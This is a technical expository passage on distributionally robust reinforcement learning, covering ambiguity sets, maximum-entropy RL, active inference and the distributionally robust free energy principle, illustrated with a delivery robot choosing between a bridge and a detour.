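Many agents cannot choose the state they start in. A robot that learns by driving, for example, sees only the situations its own driving leads to. Lu and colleagues proved that in this setting robust learning can be impossible, however much data the agent collects.

Their example has a good state with a reward of 1 per step and a bad state with no reward. In training, the agent starts in the good state and never leaves it. In the bad state, one of two actions is more likely to lead back to the good state. The ambiguity set is a total variation ball that includes distributions with outcomes that are impossible in training, so nature can send the agent to the bad state with probability η at each step. A good robust policy has to choose the better action there, but the training environment provides no evidence about which action that is.

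For example, suppose η = 0.1, an episode has three steps, and the better action returns the agent to the good state 90% of the time, compared with 50% for the other action. An agent that picks the worse action loses 0.04 of worst-case reward per episode. An agent that guesses at random still loses 0.02 per episode on average after a million episodes. If the agent could start in the bad state and try both actions, it would easily learn which is better. It could also learn this from a recorded dataset that covered the bad state well enough.

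Letting the agent reach the bad state by chance during training makes little difference. Lu and colleagues consider a version in which this happens with probability 2^{−H} at each step, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For H = 30, this is about one in a billion, so the agent would need an enormous number of episodes to learn how to behave there.

Learning becomes feasible if some state has a worst-case value of zero, which Lu and colleagues call the vanishing minimal value assumption. One way to satisfy it is to have a "fail state" such as a wreck, with no reward and no exit. Nature then always moves probability to the wreck, since nothing is worse, and no decision matters there. The agent can therefore compute the worst case from transitions it has seen. Under this assumption, Lu and colleagues' algorithm needs about

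$$\min\{H,1/\eta\}\cdot\frac{H^2SA}{\epsilon^2}$$

samples, which is never more than ordinary learning needs. They apply it to a shop that orders stock while demand may shift. Too large a backlog of unfilled orders puts the shop in an emergency state that serves as the fail state.

The assumption makes the worst case easy to find, but the agent may still be unprepared for less severe problems. For example, a robot that has never skidded would plan for a wreck and learn nothing about recovering from a skid. Its guarantee would still hold, because a badly handled skid is no worse than a wreck, but a robot that had practised skidding would handle the skid better.

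Another approach is to use an uncertainty set that excludes unseen states. *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) does this with χ² and KL sets, which cannot give probability to a transition that never happens in training. Its algorithm, called RVI-f or ORVIT in different versions, keeps optimistic and pessimistic estimates of each worst-case value. It chooses the action with the highest optimistic estimate, so it tends to try actions it has little data on.

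For χ² sets, the algorithm needs about H⁵(1+η)SA/ε² samples, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that no online algorithm can do much better in general. The result for KL sets is much weaker, because the upper bound contains a factor of e^{2H²}, about 10⁸⁷ for a ten-step task, that the lower bound lacks. Nobody has shown which bound is closer to the number of samples actually needed. Both KL bounds also grow as the rarest relevant transition becomes rarer, so preparing for a one-in-a-million event can still take a very large number of samples.

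Ghosh and colleagues present their method as free of structural assumptions such as fail states. For KL sets, however, it requires the number α in the duality formula to stay above some positive minimum, which rules out radii so large that nature can put all the probability on the worst outcome. The method also avoids Lu and colleagues' impossibility result because its guarantee is weaker. In the two-state example, a KL set contains no environment that sends the agent to the bad state, so any action in that state counts as optimal. If the real environment does send the agent there, the theorem guarantees nothing about its performance.

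### From tables to neural networks

Almost all of these results are for "tabular" problems, which are small enough for the agent to store a separate value for every state and action. Chen and colleagues write that even for ordinary reinforcement learning, sharp and complete results exist only in relatively basic settings. The proofs depend on counting how often each transition happened. A robot arm with seven joints and 100 positions per joint has 10¹⁴ states, so it will visit almost none of them twice. Practical systems use neural networks, which estimate the value of a new state from similar ones.

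Robustness makes this kind of estimation harder. A value function that is simple under the nominal model may be complicated under the worst case, because the worst-case distortion can differ from state to state. If the network can't represent the function that a robust Bellman update produces, each update adds an error that later updates build on. Finding the worst case also requires a separate search over α for every state and action, which is impossible when there are 10¹⁴ states.

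Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, deal with the last problem by training a second function to predict the result of this search for each state and action. They then prove that the agent's total regret over K episodes is at most about

$$\sqrt{d\,H^2B^2K},$$

plus an error for how well the second function can approximate the true answers. Regret here is the gap between the best worst-case value and that of the policy the agent used. B is a limit on the size of the quantities in the duality formula, and d measures how many different kinds of error the learner can encounter. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, so it can apply to very large problems if d is small.

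The theorem requires every robust update of a function in the chosen class to stay in that class. This is a strong condition, and a designer can't easily check it for a particular neural network. Ghosh and colleagues argue that large enough networks can approximate the second function well, but training may not find such a network. Their algorithm must also find the most optimistic function among all those that fit the data, which is impractical to do exactly with a neural network. The theorem again excludes transitions that never happen in training. Allowing general function classes also weakens the guarantee in small problems. With 10 states and 4 actions, the χ² bound is about 40 times as large as the one for the tabular algorithm.

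*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) extends this kind of bound to several agents that learn together, again with an error term for approximating the second function. Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, show that a team can fail to choose the best joint action if each agent plans for its own worst case. For example, if two robots are carrying a crate, one might plan for a slippery floor and the other for a heavy load, and they might choose movements that don't fit together. Qu and colleagues instead have all the agents plan for the single model that is worst for the team.

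### What the guarantees cover after deployment

As with a single decision, the main guarantee for a deployed agent is an upper bound on its expected loss, which holds if the real environment is in the ambiguity set. Qu and colleagues state this guarantee for teams, but the same reasoning applies to a single agent. When the agent has learned its nominal model from data, the bound holds only with high probability and up to a small error.

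With a rectangular set, the guarantee holds only if the real transition probabilities are within the radius for every state and action that the agent will encounter. If a robot plans ten crossings and one of the bridges has collapsed, a worst-case crash risk of 57% no longer applies, even if the model of the other nine is perfect. The 57% also limits only the average crash rate over many runs, so it doesn't prevent a crash on any particular run.

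The guarantee can be valid but of little use on long tasks. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step for 100 steps unless it is wrecked, and the worst environment in the uncertainty set wrecks it with probability 0.1 at every step. Even if the agent never takes a risk, its worst-case total is about 10 out of 100. Lu and colleagues show that when a state with zero value exists, a total variation set of radius η has the same effect as multiplying rewards by 1 − η for each step into the future, along with a milder distortion of the transition probabilities. With a radius of 0.1, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its original value. A robust agent may therefore neglect distant rewards and do badly on a long task if the real environment is mild.

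The designer can reduce this effect by making the radius smaller as the task gets longer, but the set may then exclude a persistent change such as ice. If the agent uses a neural network, its training method usually only approximates the robust Bellman equation, so the worst-case value it computes is an estimate and may be too optimistic. The designer has to test the agent in environments that differ from the training environment to find out whether that value holds.

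## How free-energy minimisation is related to robustness

An agent solving a robust Bellman equation has to search for the worst model at every step. Some popular learning methods skip this search and still produce agents that cope fairly well with changed conditions. These methods minimise a quantity called free energy, and part of the agents' robustness follows mathematically from this minimisation.

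### Expected loss plus divergence

The term comes from thermodynamics, where free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, trace how it spread to theories of the brain and of decision-making. For an agent that picks an action a from a policy π, the free energy is

$$F(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\pi}[\ell(a)]+\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q).$$

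The reference distribution q describes the behaviour that the agent is pulled towards. The temperature τ converts nats into units of loss, so a high temperature heavily penalises departures from the reference.

We can find the minimiser by writing both terms as one sum:

$$F(\pi)=\tau\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)\,e^{-\ell(a)/\tau}}=\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\tau\ln Z,$$

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{q(a)\,e^{-\ell(a)/\tau}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a q(a)\,e^{-\ell(a)/\tau}.$$

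Only the divergence from π* depends on the policy, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π = π*. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference policy reweighted by e^{−ℓ/τ}.

Suppose the delivery robot's reference gives the bridge and the detour equal probability, and τ is 1 minute per nat. With the ordinary losses of 1 for the bridge and 3 for the detour, the robot takes the bridge with probability 0.88. Its expected loss is 1.24 and the divergence term adds 0.33, for a free energy of 1.57. Always taking the bridge would lower the expected loss to 1 but raise the free energy to 1.69. With the worst-case losses for a KL radius of 0.1 nats, about 8 for the bridge and 3 for the detour, the probability of taking the bridge falls below 0.01.

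It can make sense for an agent to sometimes take the worse route, because finding the better one takes computation. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, treat the divergence as a measure of that computation. The agent starts with a habit q and moves away from it only as far as the improvement justifies the computation. They show that for large n, an agent with a temperature of 1/n chooses almost like one that draws n options at random and takes the best.

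### The same formula for nature's choices

With the signs reversed, the same derivation covers nature's choice of an outcome. It gives Hansen and Sargent's penalty version of worst-case planning, in which the value of an option at a price of α per nat is

$$\alpha\ln\mathbb E_{\bar p}\big[e^{\ell/\alpha}\big].$$

The bridge has a value of 1.7 at α = 100 and 3.1 at α = 50, while the detour has a value of 3 for any α.

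Engineers in risk-sensitive control minimise the same expression, but they may do so because they dislike variable losses, even if they trust the model completely. When α is large, the value is roughly the average loss plus the variance of the loss divided by 2α. For the bridge at α = 100 this gives 1.5, a little below the exact value of 1.7 because the approximation understates rare, extreme losses. A designer who is certain of the 1% crash rate but especially dislikes crashes can therefore build the same robot as one who doubts the 1%, and nobody could tell from the robot's choices which designer built it.

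Ortega and Braun write both uses as one formula. For a utility U and an inverse temperature β, it is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_x q(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}.$$

As β rises towards infinity, the value approaches the best possible utility. At β = 0 it is the average, and as β falls towards minus infinity it approaches the worst. Ortega and Braun give every node of a decision tree its own β and recover the standard planning rules as special cases:

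| Situation | β where the agent chooses | β elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planning under chance | ∞ | 0 |
| Chess against a perfect opponent | ∞ | −∞ |
| Backgammon | ∞ | 0 for the dice, −∞ for the opponent |
| Robot facing nature at 50 minutes per nat | ∞ | −1/50 |

Most free-energy methods in machine learning use a finite, positive β for the agent's actions and a β of zero for nature. This makes the agent's choices more random without making it more pessimistic about the bridge. Randomness and pessimism can even work against each other. A robot with τ = 1 that also penalises nature by 50 minutes per nat values the routes at 3.1 and 3, and still takes the bridge 48% of the time.

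### Active inference

The best-known use of free energy is in neuroscience, where Karl Friston's free energy principle holds that perception and action both minimise it. Gottwald and Braun trace the principle to models of how the brain predicts its sensory input. Applied to agents, the principle is called active inference.

For perception, the principle amounts to Bayesian inference. The agent chooses a belief about the hidden state of the world, with its prior as the reference. The loss of a state is −ln p(observation | state), so reweighting the prior by e^{−ℓ} multiplies it by the likelihood, which is Bayes' rule. For example, a robot may think ice has a 10% probability and then see frost, which appears on 80% of icy days and 20% of other days. Ice then has a 31% probability under the belief with the lowest free energy.

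Action is harder, because the agent has not yet made the observations that its actions will lead to. Active-inference agents therefore minimise an expected free energy, usually written as

$$G(\pi)=-\mathbb E_\pi[\ln p(o)]-I(\pi).$$

Here p(o) is part of the agent's generative model and gives high probability to the observations o that its designer wants. I(π) is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state. The robot might, for example, go slightly out of its way to pass a thermometer.

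Supporters present expected free energy as the natural extension of free energy to the future. Critics object that it does not follow from the free-energy principle. Averaging the ordinary free energy over the observations that the agent expects gives a quantity that does not reward learning. The usual formula replaces the agent's belief after each observation with its belief beforehand, which subtracts exactly the expected information gain. On this view, the agent's curiosity comes from the substitution, and the substitution needs a separate justification. Supporters have offered other derivations from different assumptions.

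An agent that uses active inference averages over its own generative model. A robot whose model fixes the crash rate on a bridge at 1% will plan with 1% and expect to learn nothing about that rate by testing the bridge. Gottwald and Braun distinguish active inference from the approach in which free energy is a trade-off between loss and uncertainty. They connect this second approach with decisions under model uncertainty.

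### Entropy and changes in reward

In reinforcement learning, the usual reference is a uniform distribution over actions. The policy's KL divergence from it is then a constant minus the policy's entropy, −Σπ ln π, which measures how random the policy is. Minimising free energy therefore means maximising the expected reward plus a bonus for randomness. This is called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and soft actor-critic is a widely used algorithm for it.

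Such a policy solves a worst-case problem in which the opponent changes the rewards. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which changes are allowed. In terms of losses, the opponent can add any amounts Δ(a) that satisfy

$$\sum_a q(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}\le1$$

in each state. By the same duality as for KL sets, the largest expected loss under these changes equals the free energy. In the delivery example, the worst change raises the bridge's loss from 1 to 1.57 and lowers the detour's from 3 to 1.57. The robot then has no reason to prefer either route, and its expected loss is exactly the free energy.

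Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, had earlier proved a similar result using entropy without a reference distribution. Strangely, their protected set excludes the original rewards, and a higher temperature seems to make the policy less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that the worst change in this set can only improve rewards. For the robot, it would lower both losses to 0.87. Including the reference distribution removes the problem. The policy is the same in both analyses because the two objectives differ only by a constant (ln 2 here), but that constant determines which changes the guarantee covers.

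### Entropy and changes in dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine's main theorem is about transition models. It applies to tasks of T steps with positive rewards r. To protect the original objective, the designer has to train on a more pessimistic reward,

$$\bar r=\frac1T\ln r(s,a)+\mathcal H[s'\,|\,s,a],$$

where the last term is the entropy of the next state. The logarithm makes low rewards count for more, and the entropy term favours places where the dynamics are already random, which leaves an opponent less to exploit. If J is the maximum-entropy objective under this reward, then the expected total of the original reward is at least T·e^J for every transition model in a certain set.

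The size of that set depends on the trained policy, so the designer does not choose the set and learns its size only after training. The size is at least the number of steps times the policy's average entropy. The distance that defines the set is large when a common transition becomes rare, whereas KL divergence mainly penalises a rare transition becoming common. In one of Eysenbach and Levine's examples, an object moves with random noise, and the opponent may push it off course only if the noise also increases. A steady push with unchanged noise is infinitely far away by their measure, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. They acknowledge that maximum-entropy learning may not be robust over ordinary KL sets, and that the pessimistic reward is hard to compute without a good model of the dynamics.

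Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) later ruled out an exact equivalence. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* proves that no bonus that depends only on the policy and the nominal transition model can turn the ordinary objective into the worst case over a set of transition models. To see why, suppose every state gives the same reward. Changing the transitions then makes no difference, so the worst case equals the ordinary value and the bonus has to be zero. But an entropy bonus would still be larger for an agent that acts more randomly. A correct bonus would have to depend on the rewards, because a wrong transition probability matters only if some next states are better than others.

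Entropy can still help in practice. Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robot arms to push a puck to a target, then put an obstacle in the way. The policy from standard training always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy policy used many routes and often got past it. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst way to move the hole. Both policies handled small shifts, but only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded when the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 cm. Maximum-entropy training also did at least as well as two purpose-built robust methods when the masses of simulated robots changed. These benefits required a fairly large entropy bonus.

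Random actions mostly produce small variations on one route, which help little if something blocks the whole route. Ashlag and colleagues therefore also tested a bonus for visiting many different states. After training on an empty grid, agents with this bonus did much better than the others when a large wall appeared. Action entropy did slightly better when small obstacles were scattered everywhere. However, the state bonus is harder to estimate, and with only a few trial runs per estimate, it could do worse than action entropy. This problem was barely visible in the agents' performance in the training environment.

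An entropy bonus can also make an agent worse. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes a task in which the agent first moves to a good or a bad state. In the good state, actions within a tenth of the available range earn 1 and all others lose 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1, so the agent can act randomly without losing more. At a temperature of 1, the resulting entropy bonus makes the bad state worth about −0.3, compared with −0.6 for the good one. The maximum-entropy optimum therefore favours the bad state, and more training would not help. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simulated quadcopter. Soft actor-critic learned to fly it under simplified physics but always failed under realistic physics, where an algorithm without the maximum-entropy objective could succeed.

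Ashlag and colleagues prove that, for any size of entropy bonus and any chosen amount, there is a task in which the bonus lowers the average result of an agent's worst runs by that amount. The best size of bonus also varies between systems. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tests on two chaotic systems with noisy observations. In both, more entropy at first made the controller more robust. Beyond a certain point, adding more still helped in one system but did harm in the other.

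### Maximum diffusion learning

Random actions do not always lead to varied experience. If a robot's motors can barely move it sideways, random commands will leave it near the same line. Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey (2023), in *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning*, demonstrated this with a simulated point that had to reach a target. As they weakened its sideways control, two standard algorithms that maximise action entropy stopped reaching the target, although the task was still possible.

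Berrueta and colleagues' method makes the agent's path through its states as random as its body allows. Given how far the state can fluctuate in a short time, the distribution over continuous paths with the highest entropy is a diffusion, the kind of motion by which ink spreads through water. The agent minimises the KL divergence between its own paths and this diffusion, reweighted to favour high rewards. This is again free-energy minimisation, with whole paths in place of single actions and the diffusion as the reference model. In practice, they take an existing planning algorithm and add a bonus for states from which the agent can move in many directions.

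The method provably reduces to maximum-entropy learning when the agent's body imposes no correlations between successive states, so the robustness results for maximum-entropy learning then apply to it. It is also provably robust to random initial conditions. If some efficient algorithm can solve the task, runs that start differently end up performing equally well. This differs from robustness to a wrong transition model, and it requires that the agent can return to any state, so it does not apply to a robot that can wreck itself. In one test, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to learn in a single uninterrupted run, in which it could flip onto its back. The method still did better than the two standard algorithms, but its results varied much more between runs.

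One experiment changed the dynamics between training and testing. Berrueta and colleagues trained three-link simulated swimmers with either a light or a heavy tail, then swapped the bodies. Agents trained with the two standard algorithms got worse after either swap, even the swap to the light tail, which is easier to control. Maximum diffusion agents trained with the heavy tail improved when they received the light one. Those trained with the light tail also did better with the heavy tail than those trained with the heavy tail. Berrueta and colleagues attribute this partly to the wider range of states that a light-tailed swimmer visits. The experiment tests only one physical change, and nobody specified in advance how large a change the agents should withstand.

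### What the designer can adjust

A designer who uses any of these methods can adjust the temperature, and often the reference, but neither is a good way to make the robot allow for an icy bridge. When the reference q is a coin toss, the condition on reward changes allows the bridge's loss to rise only if the detour's loss falls, so the set excludes an icy bridge beside an unchanged detour at every temperature. Raising τ to 10 reduces the robot's use of the bridge to 55%, but only because it moves the robot closer to a coin toss. If the detour were the dangerous route, the same adjustment would still send the robot there more often. A reference that favours the detour would work, but the designer would need to know which route is safer before choosing it.

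The budget ε in Ashlag and colleagues' version of the reward result does not solve this problem, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. A larger budget adds more changes to the set, including ones that only make things worse, but it raises the guaranteed limit on the loss by ε for every policy. With τ = 1, a budget of 6.3 minutes is enough to include a bridge with a loss of 8. The robot still takes the bridge 88% of the time, and its expected loss is guaranteed to be at most 7.9, although always taking the detour would guarantee 3. The robot avoids the bridge only if the free energy itself includes the loss of 8. This requires first finding the worst case over a chosen set of environments, as the distributionally robust free energy principle does.

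## The distributionally robust free energy principle

The distributionally robust free energy principle, or DR-FREE, combines free-energy minimisation with an ambiguity set that the designer chooses. For each action, the agent finds the largest free energy that any environment in the set could produce. It then picks the policy that minimises this worst case. Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues proposed the method in *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). Karl Friston, whose free energy principle it extends, is a co-author.

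### The true environment, the nominal model and the generative model

DR-FREE uses three models of what happens after an action: the true environment p, the nominal model p̄ and the generative model q. The generative model is the reference that the agent tries to stay close to, so it doesn't have to be a prediction.

Suppose the delivery robot's bridge is icy and has a real crash rate of 5%, while the nominal model still has the dry rate of 1%. The robot's designer wants the parcels to arrive, and might choose a generative model with a crash rate of only 0.1%. The generative model also includes an action prior, which is the probability of each action before the robot considers any losses. In the examples below, the action prior gives the bridge and the detour a probability of 50% each.

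The designer can't give crashes a probability of zero in q, because every environment with crashes would then have infinite free energy. Shafiei and colleagues exclude environments with infinite free energy from the ambiguity set, and assume q gives nonzero probability to every next state that is possible under p̄. Without this assumption, a designer who ruled out crashes in q would also remove them from the ambiguity set, and the robot would plan as if the bridge were safe.

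### The min–max problem

Let ℓ(s) be the loss from being in state s and c(a) the cost of taking action a. Over N steps, the problem is

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{p}\;\Big\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{0:N}\,\|\,q_{0:N})+\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{N}\ell(s_k)+c(a_k)\Big]\Big\},$$

where nature's choice of p has to satisfy

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot|s,a)\,\|\,\bar p(\cdot|s,a)\big)\le\eta(s,a)$$

for every state and action. Here p_{0:N} is the distribution of complete runs when the agent follows the policy π in environment p, and q_{0:N} is the distribution of runs under the generative model. There is no separate temperature, so one nat of divergence counts as much as one unit of loss.

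The radius η(s,a) can vary with the state and action, so a designer can use a small radius for a bridge that the robot has crossed thousands of times and a large one for a lane it has barely explored. The method takes the radius as an input, and Shafiei and colleagues leave estimating it to future work. The ambiguity set is rectangular, which can make the agent overcautious on long tasks.

In DR-FREE, "ambiguity" means doubt about the probabilities themselves, as it does for Ellsberg's urn, so a robot that knows its model is exactly right faces none. Active inference usually uses the word differently. One standard formula, which *Reframing the expected free energy* discusses, splits the expected free energy into "risk over states plus ambiguity", where ambiguity is the average entropy of the observations when the hidden state is known. For example, if frost appears on 80% of icy days and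 20% of other days, the ambiguity is 0.50 nats, even if the robot knows both percentages exactly.

A designer can express a goal through the losses, the generative model q, or both, because the two are partly interchangeable. Shafiei and colleagues show that the problem has the same solution if the designer multiplies q by e^{−loss}, rescales it and drops the loss term. For example, a crash loss of 100 has the same effect as multiplying the crash probability in q by e^{−100} before rescaling.

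### Reducing nature's choice to one number

The divergence between two distributions of complete runs is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. The agent can therefore work backwards from the last step, as with the robust Bellman equation. Let V(s) be the lowest worst-case free energy achievable from state s onwards, with V = 0 after the last step. The cost-to-go of a next state s′ is C(s′) = ℓ(s′) + V(s′). For each state and action, nature then solves

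$$\max_{p:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|\bar p)\le\eta}\Big\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathbb E_p[C(s')]\Big\}.$$

Ordinary KL-based robust planning finds the worst case by maximising only an average under p, which is linear in p. The additional divergence term is convex in p, which generally makes the maximisation hard because there can be many local maxima. Shafiei and colleagues reviewed related methods, including distributionally robust Q-learning, and found that they rely on a linear objective.

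What makes this case manageable is that ln(p/q) = ln(p/p̄) + ln(p̄/q). Averaging over p gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathbb E_p[C]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\bar p)+\mathbb E_p[h],\qquad h(s')=\ln\frac{\bar p(s')}{q(s')}+C(s').$$

The only non-linear term on the right is the divergence from p̄, which the constraint limits to η. If nature uses its whole budget, this term equals η. Nature then only has to maximise the average of h over a KL ball, and the duality formula for a single decision already solves that problem. The maximum is η + c̃, where

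$$\tilde c(s,a)=\min_{\alpha\ge0}\Big\{\alpha\ln\mathbb E_{\bar p}\big[e^{h/\alpha}\big]+\alpha\eta\Big\}.$$

The expression in braces is convex in α, so any local minimum that a numerical search finds is also the global minimum. The agent doesn't have to identify the worst environment, because it needs only the value of the free energy there.

The sum η + c̃ is the cost of ambiguity. Shafiei and colleagues assume that losses are bounded and nonnegative, and prove that c̃ is then nonnegative too. An action's cost of ambiguity is therefore at least its radius η, even if every possible outcome is harmless.

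In the bridge example, suppose first that q = p̄, so h equals the loss. At a radius of 0.1 nats, the worst crash rate is again 8.05%, c̃ is 8.05 and the cost of ambiguity is 8.15. If the crash rate in the generative model is instead one in a thousand, a crash adds ln(0.01/0.001) = 2.3 to h, and the cost of ambiguity rises to 8.33.

The formula is exact only if nature can use its whole budget on the worst case. It can when the next state is continuous, like the positions in the robot experiments, but not when there are only a few discrete outcomes and the radius is large. In the two-outcome bridge example, nature can at most make a crash certain, which is ln 100 or 4.6 nats away from p̄. At a radius of 10 nats, the formula gives a cost of 110, but the true maximum is 104.6. A designer with a small discrete problem should therefore check the radius against the largest divergence possible for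 each action.

### The policy

The agent now has a fixed cost for each action, and all that remains is an ordinary free-energy problem. Its solution is again the action prior, reweighted according to each action's cost:

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{q(a|s)\,e^{-c(a)-\eta(s,a)-\tilde c(s,a)}}{Z(s)},\qquad V(s)=-\ln Z(s),$$

where Z(s) is the sum of the numerators over all actions. The agent adds V(s) to the loss ℓ(s) to get the cost-to-go for the previous step, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the first one.

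Suppose the robot has two crossings left. The detour has an action cost of 3 minutes, a crash has a loss of 100 and ends the run, both routes have a radius of 0.1, and q = p̄ for the next state. Also suppose the detour has a few harmless variations, such as the robot's exact position on arrival, so that nature can shift the distribution there by 0.1 nats without causing any delay.

At the last crossing, the bridge has a cost of 8.15 and the detour 3.1. The robot takes the bridge with a probability of 0.6%, and V = 3.79. Of this, 3 is the delay, 0.1 is the detour's radius, and nearly all of the rest is the policy's divergence from a coin toss, which is ln 2 = 0.69 nats for a policy that always takes the same route. One crossing earlier, a safe arrival has a cost-to-go of 3.79. The bridge then has a cost of 11.6 and the detour 6.9, so the robot again almost always takes the detour, and V =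 7.57. The robust Bellman equation gave values of 3 and 6 for the same two crossings.

If the true environment is within the radius for every state and action, the agent's free energy from its starting state s is at most V(s). Since divergences are never negative, its expected loss is also at most V(s). This limit can be loose. With one crossing left, the limit is 3.79 minutes, but the robot's largest possible expected loss within the radius is 3.03 minutes.

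### The algorithm

At each step, the published algorithm does the following for every available action:

1. It draws possible next states from p̄.
2. It computes h for each of them.
3. It finds the α that minimises the convex expression, with an average over the samples in place of the exact expectation.
4. It adds the radius.

It then multiplies each action's prior probability by the exponential, rescales the results and draws an action at random.

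Sampling can miss rare dangers. In a timing test, Shafiei and colleagues used 50 samples. If a crash has a nominal probability of 1%, 50 samples will include no crash about 60% of the time. The algorithm would then compute a c̃ of zero for the bridge, because it can only reweight the outcomes it has drawn. This matters less if the nominal model is a narrow bell curve around the expected position and the loss changes smoothly, because 50 samples then represent the possible outcomes fairly well.

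Planning several steps ahead also takes a lot of computation, because the agent needs V at every sampled next state. With 25 actions and 50 samples for each, a three-step plan would have to evaluate about 1.6 million states before the third step, unless the agent stored or approximated the values. In all their DR-FREE experiments, Shafiei and colleagues' agents planned only one step ahead, so the cost-to-go was just the loss of the next state.

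### When the radius is very small or very large

As η approaches zero, c̃ approaches

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,q)+\mathbb E_{\bar p}[C],$$

and DR-FREE gives the ordinary free-energy policy for the nominal model. For small radii, Shafiei and colleagues' proof shows that c̃ is approximately the mean of h under p̄ plus its standard deviation times √(2η). Because of the square root, even a small radius can have a noticeable effect. On the bridge, a radius of 0.0001 nats adds 0.14 minutes and a radius of 0.01 adds 1.7.

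As the radius grows, c̃ stops increasing once it reaches the largest possible value of h, but η increases without limit. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that the policy of a very unsure agent depends only on the generative model and the radius. This is true if the differences in radius between actions also grow, as they do when a designer multiplies every radius by the same factor. But if all actions have the same radius, η cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, and the policy then depends on the worst possible outcome of each action. With a radius of 10 nats on both routes, the cost is over 100 for the bridge and 13 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

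The result is very different if only the detour has a large radius. Suppose the robot knows the bridge well and has a radius of 0.1 there. It has hardly explored the detour, which has many branching paths, so its radius there is 10. All of the paths take 3 minutes and none is dangerous.

| Route | Radius η | Worst-case loss (minutes) | Total cost in DR-FREE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.1 | 8.05 | 8.15 |
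| Detour | 10 | 3 | 13 |

DR-FREE makes the robot avoid the unfamiliar detour rather than the dangerous bridge, so it takes the bridge 99% of the time. In the worst environment in the ambiguity set, it loses 8.0 minutes on average, whereas always taking the detour would guarantee a loss of 3 minutes. A planner that used the same set but minimised only the worst-case loss would take the detour.

This example assumes that q = p̄, that the detour has enough harmless variations for nature to use 10 nats there, and that one minute counts as much as one nat. The designer chooses the last of these, and the choice can change the robot's decision. If each minute counts as two nats, the total is 16.2 for the bridge and 16.0 for the detour, so the robot slightly prefers the detour. With a higher weight on losses, the robot behaves more like an ordinary robust planner. With equal weights, it switches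 to the bridge when the detour's radius passes 5.15.

The preference for familiar actions follows from the sign of the divergence term. In Hansen and Sargent's penalty version of worst-case planning, nature is penalized for every nat by which it distorts the model, whereas in DR-FREE with q = p̄, every nat raises nature's objective by one unit, even if the change harms nobody. Shafiei and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with large radii may therefore accept more physical danger to avoid a mismatch with its model. In one of their tests, raising the radius by 50% made a robot head for its goal through an obstacle.

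Avoiding unfamiliar actions can still be sensible if the designer may have overlooked a hazard, such as flooding on the detour. A penalty for unfamiliarity makes the robot less likely to take the detour, even if the ambiguity set leaves the hazard out. The penalty is the same whether the unfamiliar part of the route is dangerous or harmless, so it works best where unfamiliar places are more dangerous.

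### What it costs to be unsure

Shafiei and colleagues prove that an agent facing ambiguity can't outperform an agent without it. Their proof compares two minimum free energies. The first is the lowest free energy achievable when the environment is exactly p̄ and the agent knows this. The second is the lowest worst-case free energy over the ambiguity set. The set contains p̄, so a policy's worst-case free energy can't be lower than its free energy under p̄. For one crossing with a radius of 0.1 on both routes, the two values are 1.57 and 3.79.

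These results come from agents in different environments. If both agents instead face the icy bridge, with its 5% crash rate, the ordinary free-energy agent still assumes a 1% rate, takes the bridge 88% of the time and loses an average of 4.8 minutes. The DR-FREE agent almost always takes the detour and loses an average of 3.0 minutes. An agent that ignores ambiguity can therefore do worse than one that plans for it, which is consistent with the theorem.

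The theorem is more useful for judging how much more information is worth. If further trials showed with certainty that the crash rate is 1%, the robot's guaranteed cost would fall from 3.79 to 1.57. If they showed that the rate is 5%, the cost would fall only to 3.57, because the robot would still have to take the detour most of the time.

### Doubt about the generative model

Two papers from 2026 extend the method to other kinds of error. Shafiei, Rodrigues and Russo (2026), in *Free-Energy Minimizing Policies Under Generative Model Ambiguity*, put the ambiguity set around the generative model. This could help a designer who wants a robot to behave like human couriers but has poor records of what couriers do. Nature picks a generative model q* within a distance η of the nominal one, q̄, and the resulting policy is

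$$\pi^*(a|s)\propto q(a|s)\,\exp\big(-c(a)-\mathbb E_p[\ell(s')]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q^*)\big).$$

The formula contains the true environment p, so the agent has to know the real dynamics. This version therefore does not protect against an icy bridge.

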